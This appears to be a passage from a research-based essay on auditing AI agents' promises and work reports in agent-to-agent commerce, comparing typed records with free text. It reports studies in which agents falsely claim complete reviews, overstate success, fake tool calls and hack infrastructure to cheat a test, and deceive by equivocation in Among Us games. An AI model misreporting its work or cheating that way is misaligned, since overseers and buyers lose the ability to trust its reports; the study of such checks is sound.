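In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues told six of the models either to hand parts of the review to subagents or to do everything themselves. Using subagents raised coverage. When a review was still incomplete, the models failed to disclose this 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. A buyer's agent that relies on other agents' reports should probably expect the same lack of disclosure.

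These rates don't apply to agents in general. Smyth and colleagues chose large, tangled collections because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mainly against Claude Opus. Newer models are also in use now.

A tool log is enough to refute all 409 false claims of a complete review, because in each case the agent never received at least one of the files it claimed to have reviewed. The log is less useful for checking a claim that the agent reviewed the files carefully. In 17.8% of the runs that covered every file, the agent read fewer than half of the lines.

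In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. They compared the agent's stated plan, its tool calls and its final report. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. On average, the report referred to only 9.4% of the actions. A model given only the report could reconstruct little of the log, scoring 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

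Leaving things out of a summary is normal, but these reports also changed when agents strayed from their plans. When an agent did what it had said it would do, its report tended to follow its actions. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead (a correlation of 0.55). This suggests that if the supplier's agent planned to check the stock, reserve it and book a carrier, but skipped the reservation, the buyer should worry that its report may still include the reservation.

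Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure false claims, but their method proved unreliable. They had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model judged 67% of the claims to be supported, while the human reader judged only 36% to be. They therefore draw no conclusion from the model's overall figure, though the hand-checked examples are still informative.

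A third study covers claims that are harder to refute. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. They drew on the same public collection of sessions as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, so the two studies aren't independent. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong, 69% overstated the work's success, often after the agent had done some real work.

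| Claim | What the log shows | Would the log refute it? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| the agent pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code | no push command | yes | Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich |
| the agent opened a request to merge its changes | only commands that read existing material | yes | Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich |
| "All tests pass." | searches through the test files, but no test run | it shows that the agent had no basis for the claim | Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich |
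| "Done", for a change to an existing merge request | 225 passed tests and a push to the wrong place | only if the checker compares destinations | Yang and colleagues |
| a new fix is "deployed and healthy" | a healthy result for the previous version | only if the checker compares versions | Yang and colleagues |
| a plugin should start normally | a 19-millisecond test with a stand-in for the real program | no, it shows only that nobody had tested the real case | Yang and colleagues |

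Simple software can catch a claim about an action that never happened, provided the log is complete. *Empty Commitments* applies this check to a single turn, in which a chatbot says "Reminder set" without having called a reminder tool. Catching a wrong destination or a wrong version requires a checker that can interpret what the claim was about. Yang and colleagues built one from a language model, GPT-6 Astra, with instructions based on the patterns they had found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful according to their annotations. The same model with a one-line request caught only 60%. These results are good enough to make routine checks worthwhile, although the tests all came from public coding projects.

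### What deceptive agents say

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) studies agents that had a reason to deceive, unlike the coding agents, which nobody had asked to deceive anyone. The agents played 1,100 games of a text version of *Among Us*, in which most players are crewmates with tasks to finish and a few are impostors who secretly kill them. When someone finds a body, the survivors discuss it and vote on whom to eject. Every player was a copy of Llama 3.2. Another model, Gemini, labelled each utterance with its speech act and the kind of deception it contained, if any.

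Of the utterances labelled deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language that misleads without being false, such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." Only 2.2% stated something false, 0.7% concealed a relevant fact, and the rest had no usable label. An audit that looked for explicit lies would have missed nearly all of the deceptive utterances.

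Examining assertions more closely might not help much, either. According to the published labels, 98% of all utterances were directives, such as proposals about where to go next. Assertives made up 1.7% of the impostors' speech and 0.5% of the crewmates'. Games with more equivocation also had a larger share of directives. A supplier's agent could likewise write "Let's agree the price first and sort out delivery afterwards", which asserts nothing but steers the buyer away from an awkward question. A checker that read only messages labelled "inform" would skip it.

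The speech-act figures should be treated with caution, however. Milkowski and Weninger ran the labelling three times, and just 40.9% of the utterances got the same speech-act label in all three runs. If every run had labelled 98% of the utterances as directives, at least 94% would have matched, so at least one run must have labelled far fewer as directives. The deception labels were more consistent, with 87.2% identical across the runs.

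Equivocation was also the most common label for crewmates, who had no killings to hide. Some vagueness may therefore be how the model usually writes rather than a strategy, so an auditor shouldn't treat a vague answer as proof of deception. Vagueness didn't help the impostors much either, since no type of deception reliably predicted who won. The study used one fairly weak model, and a stronger one might mislead more skilfully.

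Typed messages can make this kind of evasion visible, just as they reveal a missing delivery date. Suppose the buyer's agent sends a query for the unreserved quantity, and the schema allows only a number, "unknown" or "decline to answer" in reply. The supplier's agent can still avoid giving a number, but the buyer's agent can see that it hasn't given one. "Unknown" would sometimes be insincere, and a supplier may have good reasons to keep its stock level private.

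### An evidence field

A buyer who receives only a number has little to challenge. Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes this problem at Eon, a cloud data company whose assistant passes questions to specialist agents, some of them over A2A. The agents returned answers such as "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week" without enough information for a second person to check them. Eon's engineers called this the biggest gap they had found in the protocol and wrote an extension to fill it.

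Their extension puts a DataContext structure in the message's metadata. It holds the query the agent ran, the meaning of the terms, the sources and how fresh each one is, the agent's confidence with any caveats, and flags for data that needs special handling. The meaning of the terms matters because the same count can be right for one person and wrong for another. At Eon, for example, "active customer" can mean different things in different teams and regions. "In stock" could vary in the same way between two companies.

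Yang and colleagues reached a similar list from the opposite direction, by asking what would have prevented the false reports they found. They want each claim of success to name the exact version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and whatever remains unverified. Combining the two lists, the evidence for the stock report might look like this (again, no existing standard defines these fields):

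```json
"evidence": {
  "claim": { "item": "HS-20", "unreserved_quantity": 200, "as_of": "day 0, 09:00" },
  "definition": "units on the shelf minus units reserved for other orders",
  "source": "warehouse database, site 2",
  "source_last_updated": "day 0, 08:40",
  "query": "stock and reservations for HS-20",
  "result": { "on_shelf": 230, "reserved": 30 },
  "result_signed_by": "warehouse.supplier.example",
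  "not_checked": ["physical count", "carrier delays"]
}
```

With this field, the buyer could tell on day 0 that a figure was stale, because its update time would be days old. An agent that wanted to tell the lucky lie would have a signed result of 40 and would have to leave that evidence out. The definition rules out the half-truth about reserved stock. Silence about the carrier is harder to deal with, but a supplier that lists carrier delays as "not checked" at least tells the buyer what to ask about. If the supplier had already received the carrier's notice, that entry would be false.

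The signature should come from the warehouse system, not the agent, because an agent that writes its own evidence can invent it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of an incident in which agents hacked the infrastructure of the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls. The supplier also controls the warehouse system, but faking a result signed by that system would take more than one misbehaving agent.

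Evidence can also reveal more than the sender wants to share. For example, a supplier may not want a customer to know how much of its stock other customers have reserved. *Confidential Agent Messaging* (2026), an August draft of an internet standard, proposes signed and encrypted messages that carry limits on how the recipient may use the data, with an extension for A2A. The signatures would also provide evidence of what each side asserted that it can't later deny, which the draft notes is missing from existing agent protocols.

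### Testing what an agent believed

None of this shows directly that an agent said something it didn't believe. Smyth and colleagues deliberately avoid the issue by defining an overclaim as a statement contradicted by evidence in the agent's own context, whatever the agent intended. It would be useful to know whether an auditor could also establish that the agent didn't believe what it said.

Smyth and colleagues mention honesty benchmarks that first elicit a belief from a model and then pressure it to say the opposite. An auditor with a copy of the supplier's agent and its files could run the same kind of test. If the agent answers 40 whenever it is asked neutrally for the stock level, and 200 whenever a sale depends on the answer, a stale file can't explain the difference, because the files were the same both times. Milkowski and Weninger also cite 2025 work on detecting strategic deception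 with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity.

Each of these methods may measure something other than belief. Training shaped the agent's answer to a neutral question as much as it shaped the sales pitch. Milkowski and Weninger argue that language models can produce the surface patterns of deception without any intent to mislead, because their training rewarded plausible and inoffensive answers. Smyth and colleagues note that an agent's written reasoning isn't a reliable guide either, since research from 2025 found that it can omit what drove the answer. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that a coding agent that reports that its tests passed may well have "believed" they did.

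An audit probably needs only a modest notion of belief. If an agent keeps giving the same answer, and acts on it, whenever it has nothing to gain by doing otherwise, we can reasonably call that answer its belief about the stock. Comparing neutral and pressured answers can test this for a single number. But the test would show how the agent tends to behave, not what happened in one conversation on day 0, especially if the supplier has updated the model since. The buyer would also need the supplier's cooperation or a court order to run it.

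Checking the agent's context is easier, because the auditor needs only a trustworthy transcript. If the transcript shows that the agent had a query result of 40 when it reported 200, the auditor has strong evidence against the supplier without any theory of machine belief. But a supplier could keep bad news from its sales agent, for example by sending carriers' notices to a system the agent never reads. The agent would then sincerely tell every buyer that no delays were known, and it would pass both tests of belief. Singh's practical claim is more useful against this supplier than the claim of sincerity, because a company that arranges for its agent not to know about delays has no justification for letting it say there are none.

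## Combining typed records with natural-language text

Agents send both the commitment record and the evidence field alongside ordinary text. In the examples so far, the text and the record agree, but they might not always. People and language models mostly read the text, while auditing software reads the record, so a supplier could reassure the buyer in the text and commit to much less in the record. How easily it could do this depends on who writes the record and when.

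### Three ways to produce a record

In the simplest design, the sender writes both the record and the text. Roitman's message schema does this by pairing a performative with a natural-language content field. Roitman's code turns the whole message back into text for the receiving model, so the performative becomes a line of the prompt. No step checks that it fits the content.

In a second design, the agents write freely, and a model reads the conversation afterwards and fills in the record. In the third, one side proposes a record, which binds nobody until the other side confirms it. The costs below are for one offer and one acceptance, each written by a model.

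| Design | Likely mistake | Opening for a lie | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender writes both | the sender's model fills in a field that doesn't match its text | a firm promise in the text, a weak one in the record | 2 messages, 2 model calls, longer output |
| A model extracts the record | the extractor misses or misreads an agreement | wording that the other side takes as firm and the extractor doesn't, or a biased extractor | 2 messages, 3 model calls, or 4 if each company runs its own extractor |
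| Both sides confirm | both overlook the same error | a bad term that the other side approves without reading | 2 messages if the acceptance confirms the record, plus at least 1 for each correction |

Extracting data from free text has caused errors in several experiments. The first version of Albayaydh and Zhao's parser found agreements in only 70% of the smaller model's free-text negotiations, and the corrected version still missed two real agreements. In a separate auction test, their software took the first number in a reply as the bid, although some replies began with numbered reasoning, and this made one of the models look less truthful than it was.

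A language model can make similar mistakes. In *MASBench*, Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five agents look for a 20-minute meeting slot that fitted all their private calendars. In one run with free text, four agents voted yes to 08:00 on day 4, and the fifth replied only "Day 4 08:00-08:20." The model tracking the discussion left the slot pending until time ran out, so the agents never scheduled the meeting. When the agents had to vote 0 or 1 on a numbered list, they agreed on the same slot in round 3. An agent that keeps its own record can also make mistakes, as when Wei and colleagues' assistants logged cancellations from people who had no authority to cancel.

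Confirmation gives both sides a chance to catch such errors before they matter. It doesn't have to require an extra message, because the buyer's acceptance can include a hash of the record it accepts. It doesn't always need a model either. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which pairs of agents commit to shared work in Minecraft. When a proposal listed everything the receiver had to do, ordinary software could check it and turn it into a plan. This cut the average number of model calls per commitment from about 1.95 to one and saved 0.3 to 0.8 seconds.

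For the sensor order, confirmation seems worth the small extra effort. An extractor would still help find unrecorded promises, such as a refund offered halfway through a long message. The buyer's agent could then ask the supplier to confirm the refund as a separate record.

### When the text and the record disagree

Suppose the supplier's offer contains the following:

```
text:     "We should manage Friday."
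record:   200 sensors delivered, deadline_day: 7, guaranteed: true
```

The text is less firm than the record and gives a different date. Day 2 of the order is Saturday 2 January 2027, so day 7 is Thursday and Friday is day 8. The buyer accepts, pays in time and receives all 200 sensors on Friday.

If the record prevails, the supplier broke its promise. Software can apply this rule without interpreting the text, and the supplier has little reason to object to a record it wrote. But the rule also protects a supplier that writes "guaranteed by Thursday" in the text and enters day 60 in the record, unless the buyer's agent checks the record before accepting.

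Agents may also trust a record too much. In a resource-gathering game in MASBench, one agent stood on a warehouse tile and could see that the warehouse had no room left for sand. A teammate's earlier report, which the system had stored as a structured fact, listed room for four units. The agent blamed the difference on "a sync lag", trusted the report, and tried unsuccessfully to unload its sand.

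If the text prevails, the supplier may have promised nothing, since "should manage" sounds more like a forecast. If it was a promise, it was for Friday, and the supplier kept it. This rule protects people who never see the record, but someone must interpret the conversation in every dispute, and a single hedge in the text could override any record.

The third rule is that there is no commitment until the parties have resolved the difference between the text and the record. The buyer's agent asks on day 0 whether Thursday is guaranteed, and the supplier corrects either the text or the record. A2A can carry this exchange but doesn't require it. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 protocols in *Beyond Message Passing* and found that most offered little support for clarifying what a message means. Developers therefore have to handle clarification in prompts or in their own code.

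Someone also has to notice the difference, which probably takes another model call. The greater danger is that a supplier could create an ambiguity on purpose. If the market price of sensors rose by day 5, it could point to "should manage", claim it had never committed, and sell the sensors to someone else. If the price fell, it would stay silent and deliver.

A time limit removes most of that advantage. Before the buyer accepts, either side can object to a mismatch, and nobody owes anything until they have fixed it. Once the buyer accepts, the record prevails on the matters it covers. There should be an exception for mistakes that the other side must have noticed, such as a price of €40 for 200 sensors. Courts in many countries already refuse to enforce bargains of that kind.

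### Gains from structure and gains from checks

Several experiments have compared typed messages with free text, but most also changed something else. Albayaydh and Zhao, unusually, tested typed messages both with and without a checker. In the table, 100% is the best possible joint result. The figures cover only negotiations that the software recorded as successful.

| Model | Measure | Free text | Typed, unchecked | Typed and checked |
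|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | average | 75.3% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| Smaller | standard deviation | 10.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |
| Larger | average | 76.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |
| Larger | standard deviation | 9.3 | 6.6 | 5.8 |

The checker added nothing to the larger model's gain from typed messages. The smaller model's averages are too close to tell apart with only 30 negotiations per condition. The smaller model's results varied most with unchecked typed messages, and the checker almost halved that variation. The test program printed in the paper passes messages between two agents within one script, so these results concern the message schemas rather than A2A itself.

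A checker can confirm that a bid is a number and arrived in time, but not that it matches the agent's private valuation. In their auction, three agents made sealed bids for an item worth 40, 65 and 90 to them respectively, and the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid. Under this rule, a bidder can't gain by misstating what the item is worth to it. The messages were typed and checked, and with either model the agent that valued the item most won all 30 auctions. The larger model's winner bid exactly 90 every time, while the smaller model's did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

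GenCoord's main comparison kept the checks the same and changed the format. In one of its tasks, agent A knows that somebody has ordered a crafting table, and agent B knows which of them is supposed to build it. A proposal states both agents' work. In simplified form, it might look like this:

```
SELF   obtain(8 planks) > deliver(8 planks, to B)
REQ    B: craft(1 crafting table)
```

If B's plan matches, software creates two commitments, in the same four-part notation that Singh uses:

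```
C(A, B, no condition, B receives the planks)
C(B, A, B receives the planks, the table is finished)
```

The software later checks the agents' inventories to see whether each agent did its part. Zhu and colleagues trained small models (0.8 billion parameters) to coordinate through this compact language, through JSON with the same fields, or through free-form dialogue followed by extraction.

| Format | Tasks completed | Model calls | Output tokens | Bytes sent | Median time to a commitment |
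|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact language | 128 of 128 | 2.0 | 79 | 76 | 2.27 s |
| JSON | 128 of 128 | 2.0 | 268 | 303 | 7.07 s |
| Free-form dialogue | 128 of 128 | 2.5 | 266 | 1,061 | 7.13 s |

JSON is just as structured as the compact language but was almost as slow as dialogue, so the compact language saved time because agents wrote less. A2A messages use JSON, so adding a typed record to them shouldn't be expected to make agents faster.

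In another GenCoord test, agents received wrong feedback about who should build the table. They formed 403 commitments in 480 trials and fulfilled all of them, but no trial counted as a success because the wrong agent built the table. An audit would have marked all 403 commitments KEPT. Confirming a record ensures that both sides agreed to it, but they can still agree to the wrong thing.

MASBench reports larger gains from typed messages. In its question-answering task, two agents each hold half the evidence and either talk freely or tag each line as a question, a response or a final answer. In the scheduling task, the typed version replaces open discussion with a survey of free periods, a round of proposals and a vote. Agents in both versions of that task have a memory of earlier rounds.

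| Model | Answer score, free → typed | Message tokens | Meetings scheduled, free → typed | Message tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 43.4 → 49.7 | 567 → 155 | 2% → 42% | 1,763 → 2,942 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 50.9 → 55.5 | 589 → 324 | 36.5% → 62.5% | 1,805 → 933 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.4 → 55.2 | 716 → 208 | 38% → 63% | 572 → 905 |
| Qwen-Plus | 55.8 → 59.2 | 382 → 161 | 40% → 63.5% | 1,168 → 1,044 |

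We can't credit these gains to the message format alone. The typed version of the question task also told agents to think about what was still missing and to ask about conflicting evidence. In scheduling, much of the improvement may have come from holding a vote, which agents could also do in plain English. In the resource game, typed messages came with software that rejected invented coordinates and quantities, and scores rose by only 1.1 to 2.3 points when agents chose whom to message. The models tested were also small or older.

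The cleanest comparison of formats comes from *CypherMAS* (Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy, 2026), which used a task without bargaining. Each of 25 agents received a coded message that only one other agent could decode. Agents could talk only to their neighbours, so they had to pass requests along a network and send the answers back. They used either three typed actions or free text. Averaged over four network shapes, seven of the eleven models did better with free text and four did worse. Qwen3.8-27B's success rate rose from 83% with typed messages to 97% with free text, while Gemma4-31B's fell from 94% to 87%. Typed messages didn't prevent waste either. On a chain-shaped network, GLM-5.2 sent about twice as many typed messages as it needed to, and 45% were duplicates.

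Each of these figures averages only three runs, so small differences between them mean little. The experiments give no general reason to expect agents to work better just because their messages are typed. The stronger reason to put a promise in a typed record is that other people can later establish what was promised.

### Protocols that agents write for themselves

Agents could also invent a format when they need one. Marro, La Malfa and colleagues proposed a protocol for this, called Agora, in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (2024). They argue that no single format can handle every kind of message, run efficiently and be easy to adopt. For example, a standard for banking data is easy to adopt but handles only banking data, while natural language can express almost anything but requires a model call for each message.

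Agents using Agora switch between natural language and agreed formats. Two agents first talk in natural language. If they expect to have the same exchange often, they negotiate a format and record it in a plain-text "protocol document", which they identify by its hash. Each agent's model can then write code that handles later messages without calling the model again. If the code fails or an unusual request comes up, the agents return to natural language.

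In one demonstration of Agora, a tour-booking agent and a weather agent agreed on a format in which the request contained a place and a date, and the reply contained a temperature, an amount of rain and one of four weather conditions. Negotiating the format and writing the code cost $0.043, compared with $0.020 for each exchange in natural language, so the format paid for itself by the third query. In a network of 100 agents, 1,000 queries cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with natural language alone.

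The hash would help an auditor because every message points to one exact document, which neither side can later replace without detection. But the document is still prose, and each agent's model writes its own code from it, so the two programs might treat sensors as delivered at different points. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) notes that agents can share these documents without a central authority and reuse them with strangers. A supplier could therefore circulate a document that defines delivery in its own favor and hope that buyers' agents adopt it without examining it closely.

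The Agent Network Protocol has a similar negotiation step, called a meta-protocol. One agent proposes a format, and the other accepts it or suggests changes. They can then generate and test code for the agreed format before starting the task itself.

Neither approach appears to have become common in business. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025) covers Agora in detail, and *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) suggests that it could link natural language with more formal languages. Companies, however, have mostly backed A2A and MCP, which don't require agents to negotiate new formats, and there is little public evidence of companies placing orders through a negotiated protocol. Still, two of the protocols in Sander and colleagues' taxonomy use format negotiation.

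### The case for free text

Supporters of free text can argue that typed records would bring back the main weakness of the 1990s languages. Yuan and colleagues describe those languages as too dependent on handcrafted vocabularies and often too brittle for open-ended settings. Language models can handle requests that no designer foresaw. Suppose the buyer's agent wants 50 of the 200 sensors in an older casing, if the supplier still has any, and offers last year's unused batch in part payment. Two models could probably settle this in a few messages. With a schema, someone would have to define fields for substitutes and trade-ins, persuade other companies to adopt them and update everyone's software, perhaps for an order that never recurs.

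Hedged promises are an even better argument for free text. A buyer who reads "We should manage Friday" learns that delivery on Friday is likely but not certain. If the record has a single deadline field, the supplier has to overstate its confidence or leave the field empty. Agora's weather agents had the same problem on a smaller scale, since neither could report fog. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026), which compares free, semi-structured and structured messages, acknowledges that fixed options limit how freely agents can express task-specific details. Models also keep improving, so misunderstandings in free text should become rarer.

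Part of this objection calls for better records rather than fewer of them. A record can fix the result and leave the method open. In some GenCoord tests, the sender transmitted only a goal and its constraints, and the receiver met them in 100 cases by a different valid route. A record can also express a hedge, for example with fields like these, which no existing standard defines:

```json
"outcome": { "event": "delivery", "item": "sensor", "quantity": 200 },
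"expected_by_day": 8,
"probability": 0.8,
"guaranteed_by_day": 10
```

One late delivery can't refute a forecast of an 80% chance of on-time delivery. But if a supplier makes 100 such forecasts, about 80 should come true, and if only 65 do, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. A buyer can't test "should manage" this way because nobody knows what probability it stands for.

Better models also won't remove the need for records. Even if two agents understand each other perfectly, their owners can later disagree about what the agents agreed to, especially if one owner gains by disagreeing.

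The argument about novel requests is harder to answer, because writing a new schema for every unusual order would take more work than most disputes justify. The unusual details are better left in text.

### Choosing which promises to record

A reasonable compromise is selective typing, in which agents put only consequential promises in typed records and write everything else as ordinary text. For the sensors, the record would hold the price, the quantity, the deadlines, the agreed value of the trade-in and who may release each side from its commitments. Questions about the loading dock and other details of the trade-in would stay in text.

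GenCoord provides some indirect support for this approach. In a test with DeepSeek's model, agents in the dialogue condition could discuss their work freely but had to submit typed proposals and acceptances. They completed 766 of 768 tasks, compared with all 768 for agents using the compact language, and wrote 2.8 times as many tokens. Requiring typed messages only for the binding steps therefore barely reduced reliability. However, the agents were cooperating, so neither had a reason to keep a promise out of the record.

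A supplier might have a reason to keep some promises out of the typed record, so it matters who decides which promises are consequential. If the sender decides, a supplier sending a message can record its safe promises and leave the risky ones in text. For example, it might record a promise to deliver on day 7 but mention only in the text that it will replace faulty sensors free of charge.

The buyer is better placed to decide, because it knows what it is relying on. It can ask the supplier to record the replacement promise before it accepts the offer. But a large buyer could demand a record of every remark, and small suppliers would have to bear the cost. A buyer's agent may also fail to notice that a promise matters.

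A fixed threshold, such as requiring a typed record for every order above €1,000, would be easy for software to apply, but a supplier could avoid it by asking the buyer to place eight orders of €500. Price is also a poor measure of importance, since a promise to keep the buyer's plans confidential may have no price. Letting a model decide when a record is needed would bring back extraction errors and create a dispute over whose model to use.

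Agora's rule for when to use structured messages depends on how often an exchange occurs. If a company checks the weather every hour and buys a €4 million machine once in ten years, the rule would give the weather checks a precise format but might leave the purchase to natural-language chat.

It would be safer to let the party that relies on a promise decide whether it must be recorded, and to require a record by default before actions that are hard to reverse. The buyer's software would withhold payment until a confirmed record showed what the payment was for, and the supplier's software would block shipment until a record showed who owed the price. Software can enforce this without assessing the importance of any sentence, because it already controls payment and shipping. Promises outside the record would still count, though without an automatic verdict. A court or an arbitrator could read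 the text, so a supplier couldn't escape a promise just by keeping it out of the record.

Some promises turn out to matter only later. Suppose the supplier's agent writes that the driver will phone an hour before arriving, and neither side thinks this is worth recording. On day 7 the driver comes without phoning, finds the warehouse closed and leaves with the sensors. The delivery is late because the driver didn't phone, and the buyer's only evidence of the promise is a line of text.
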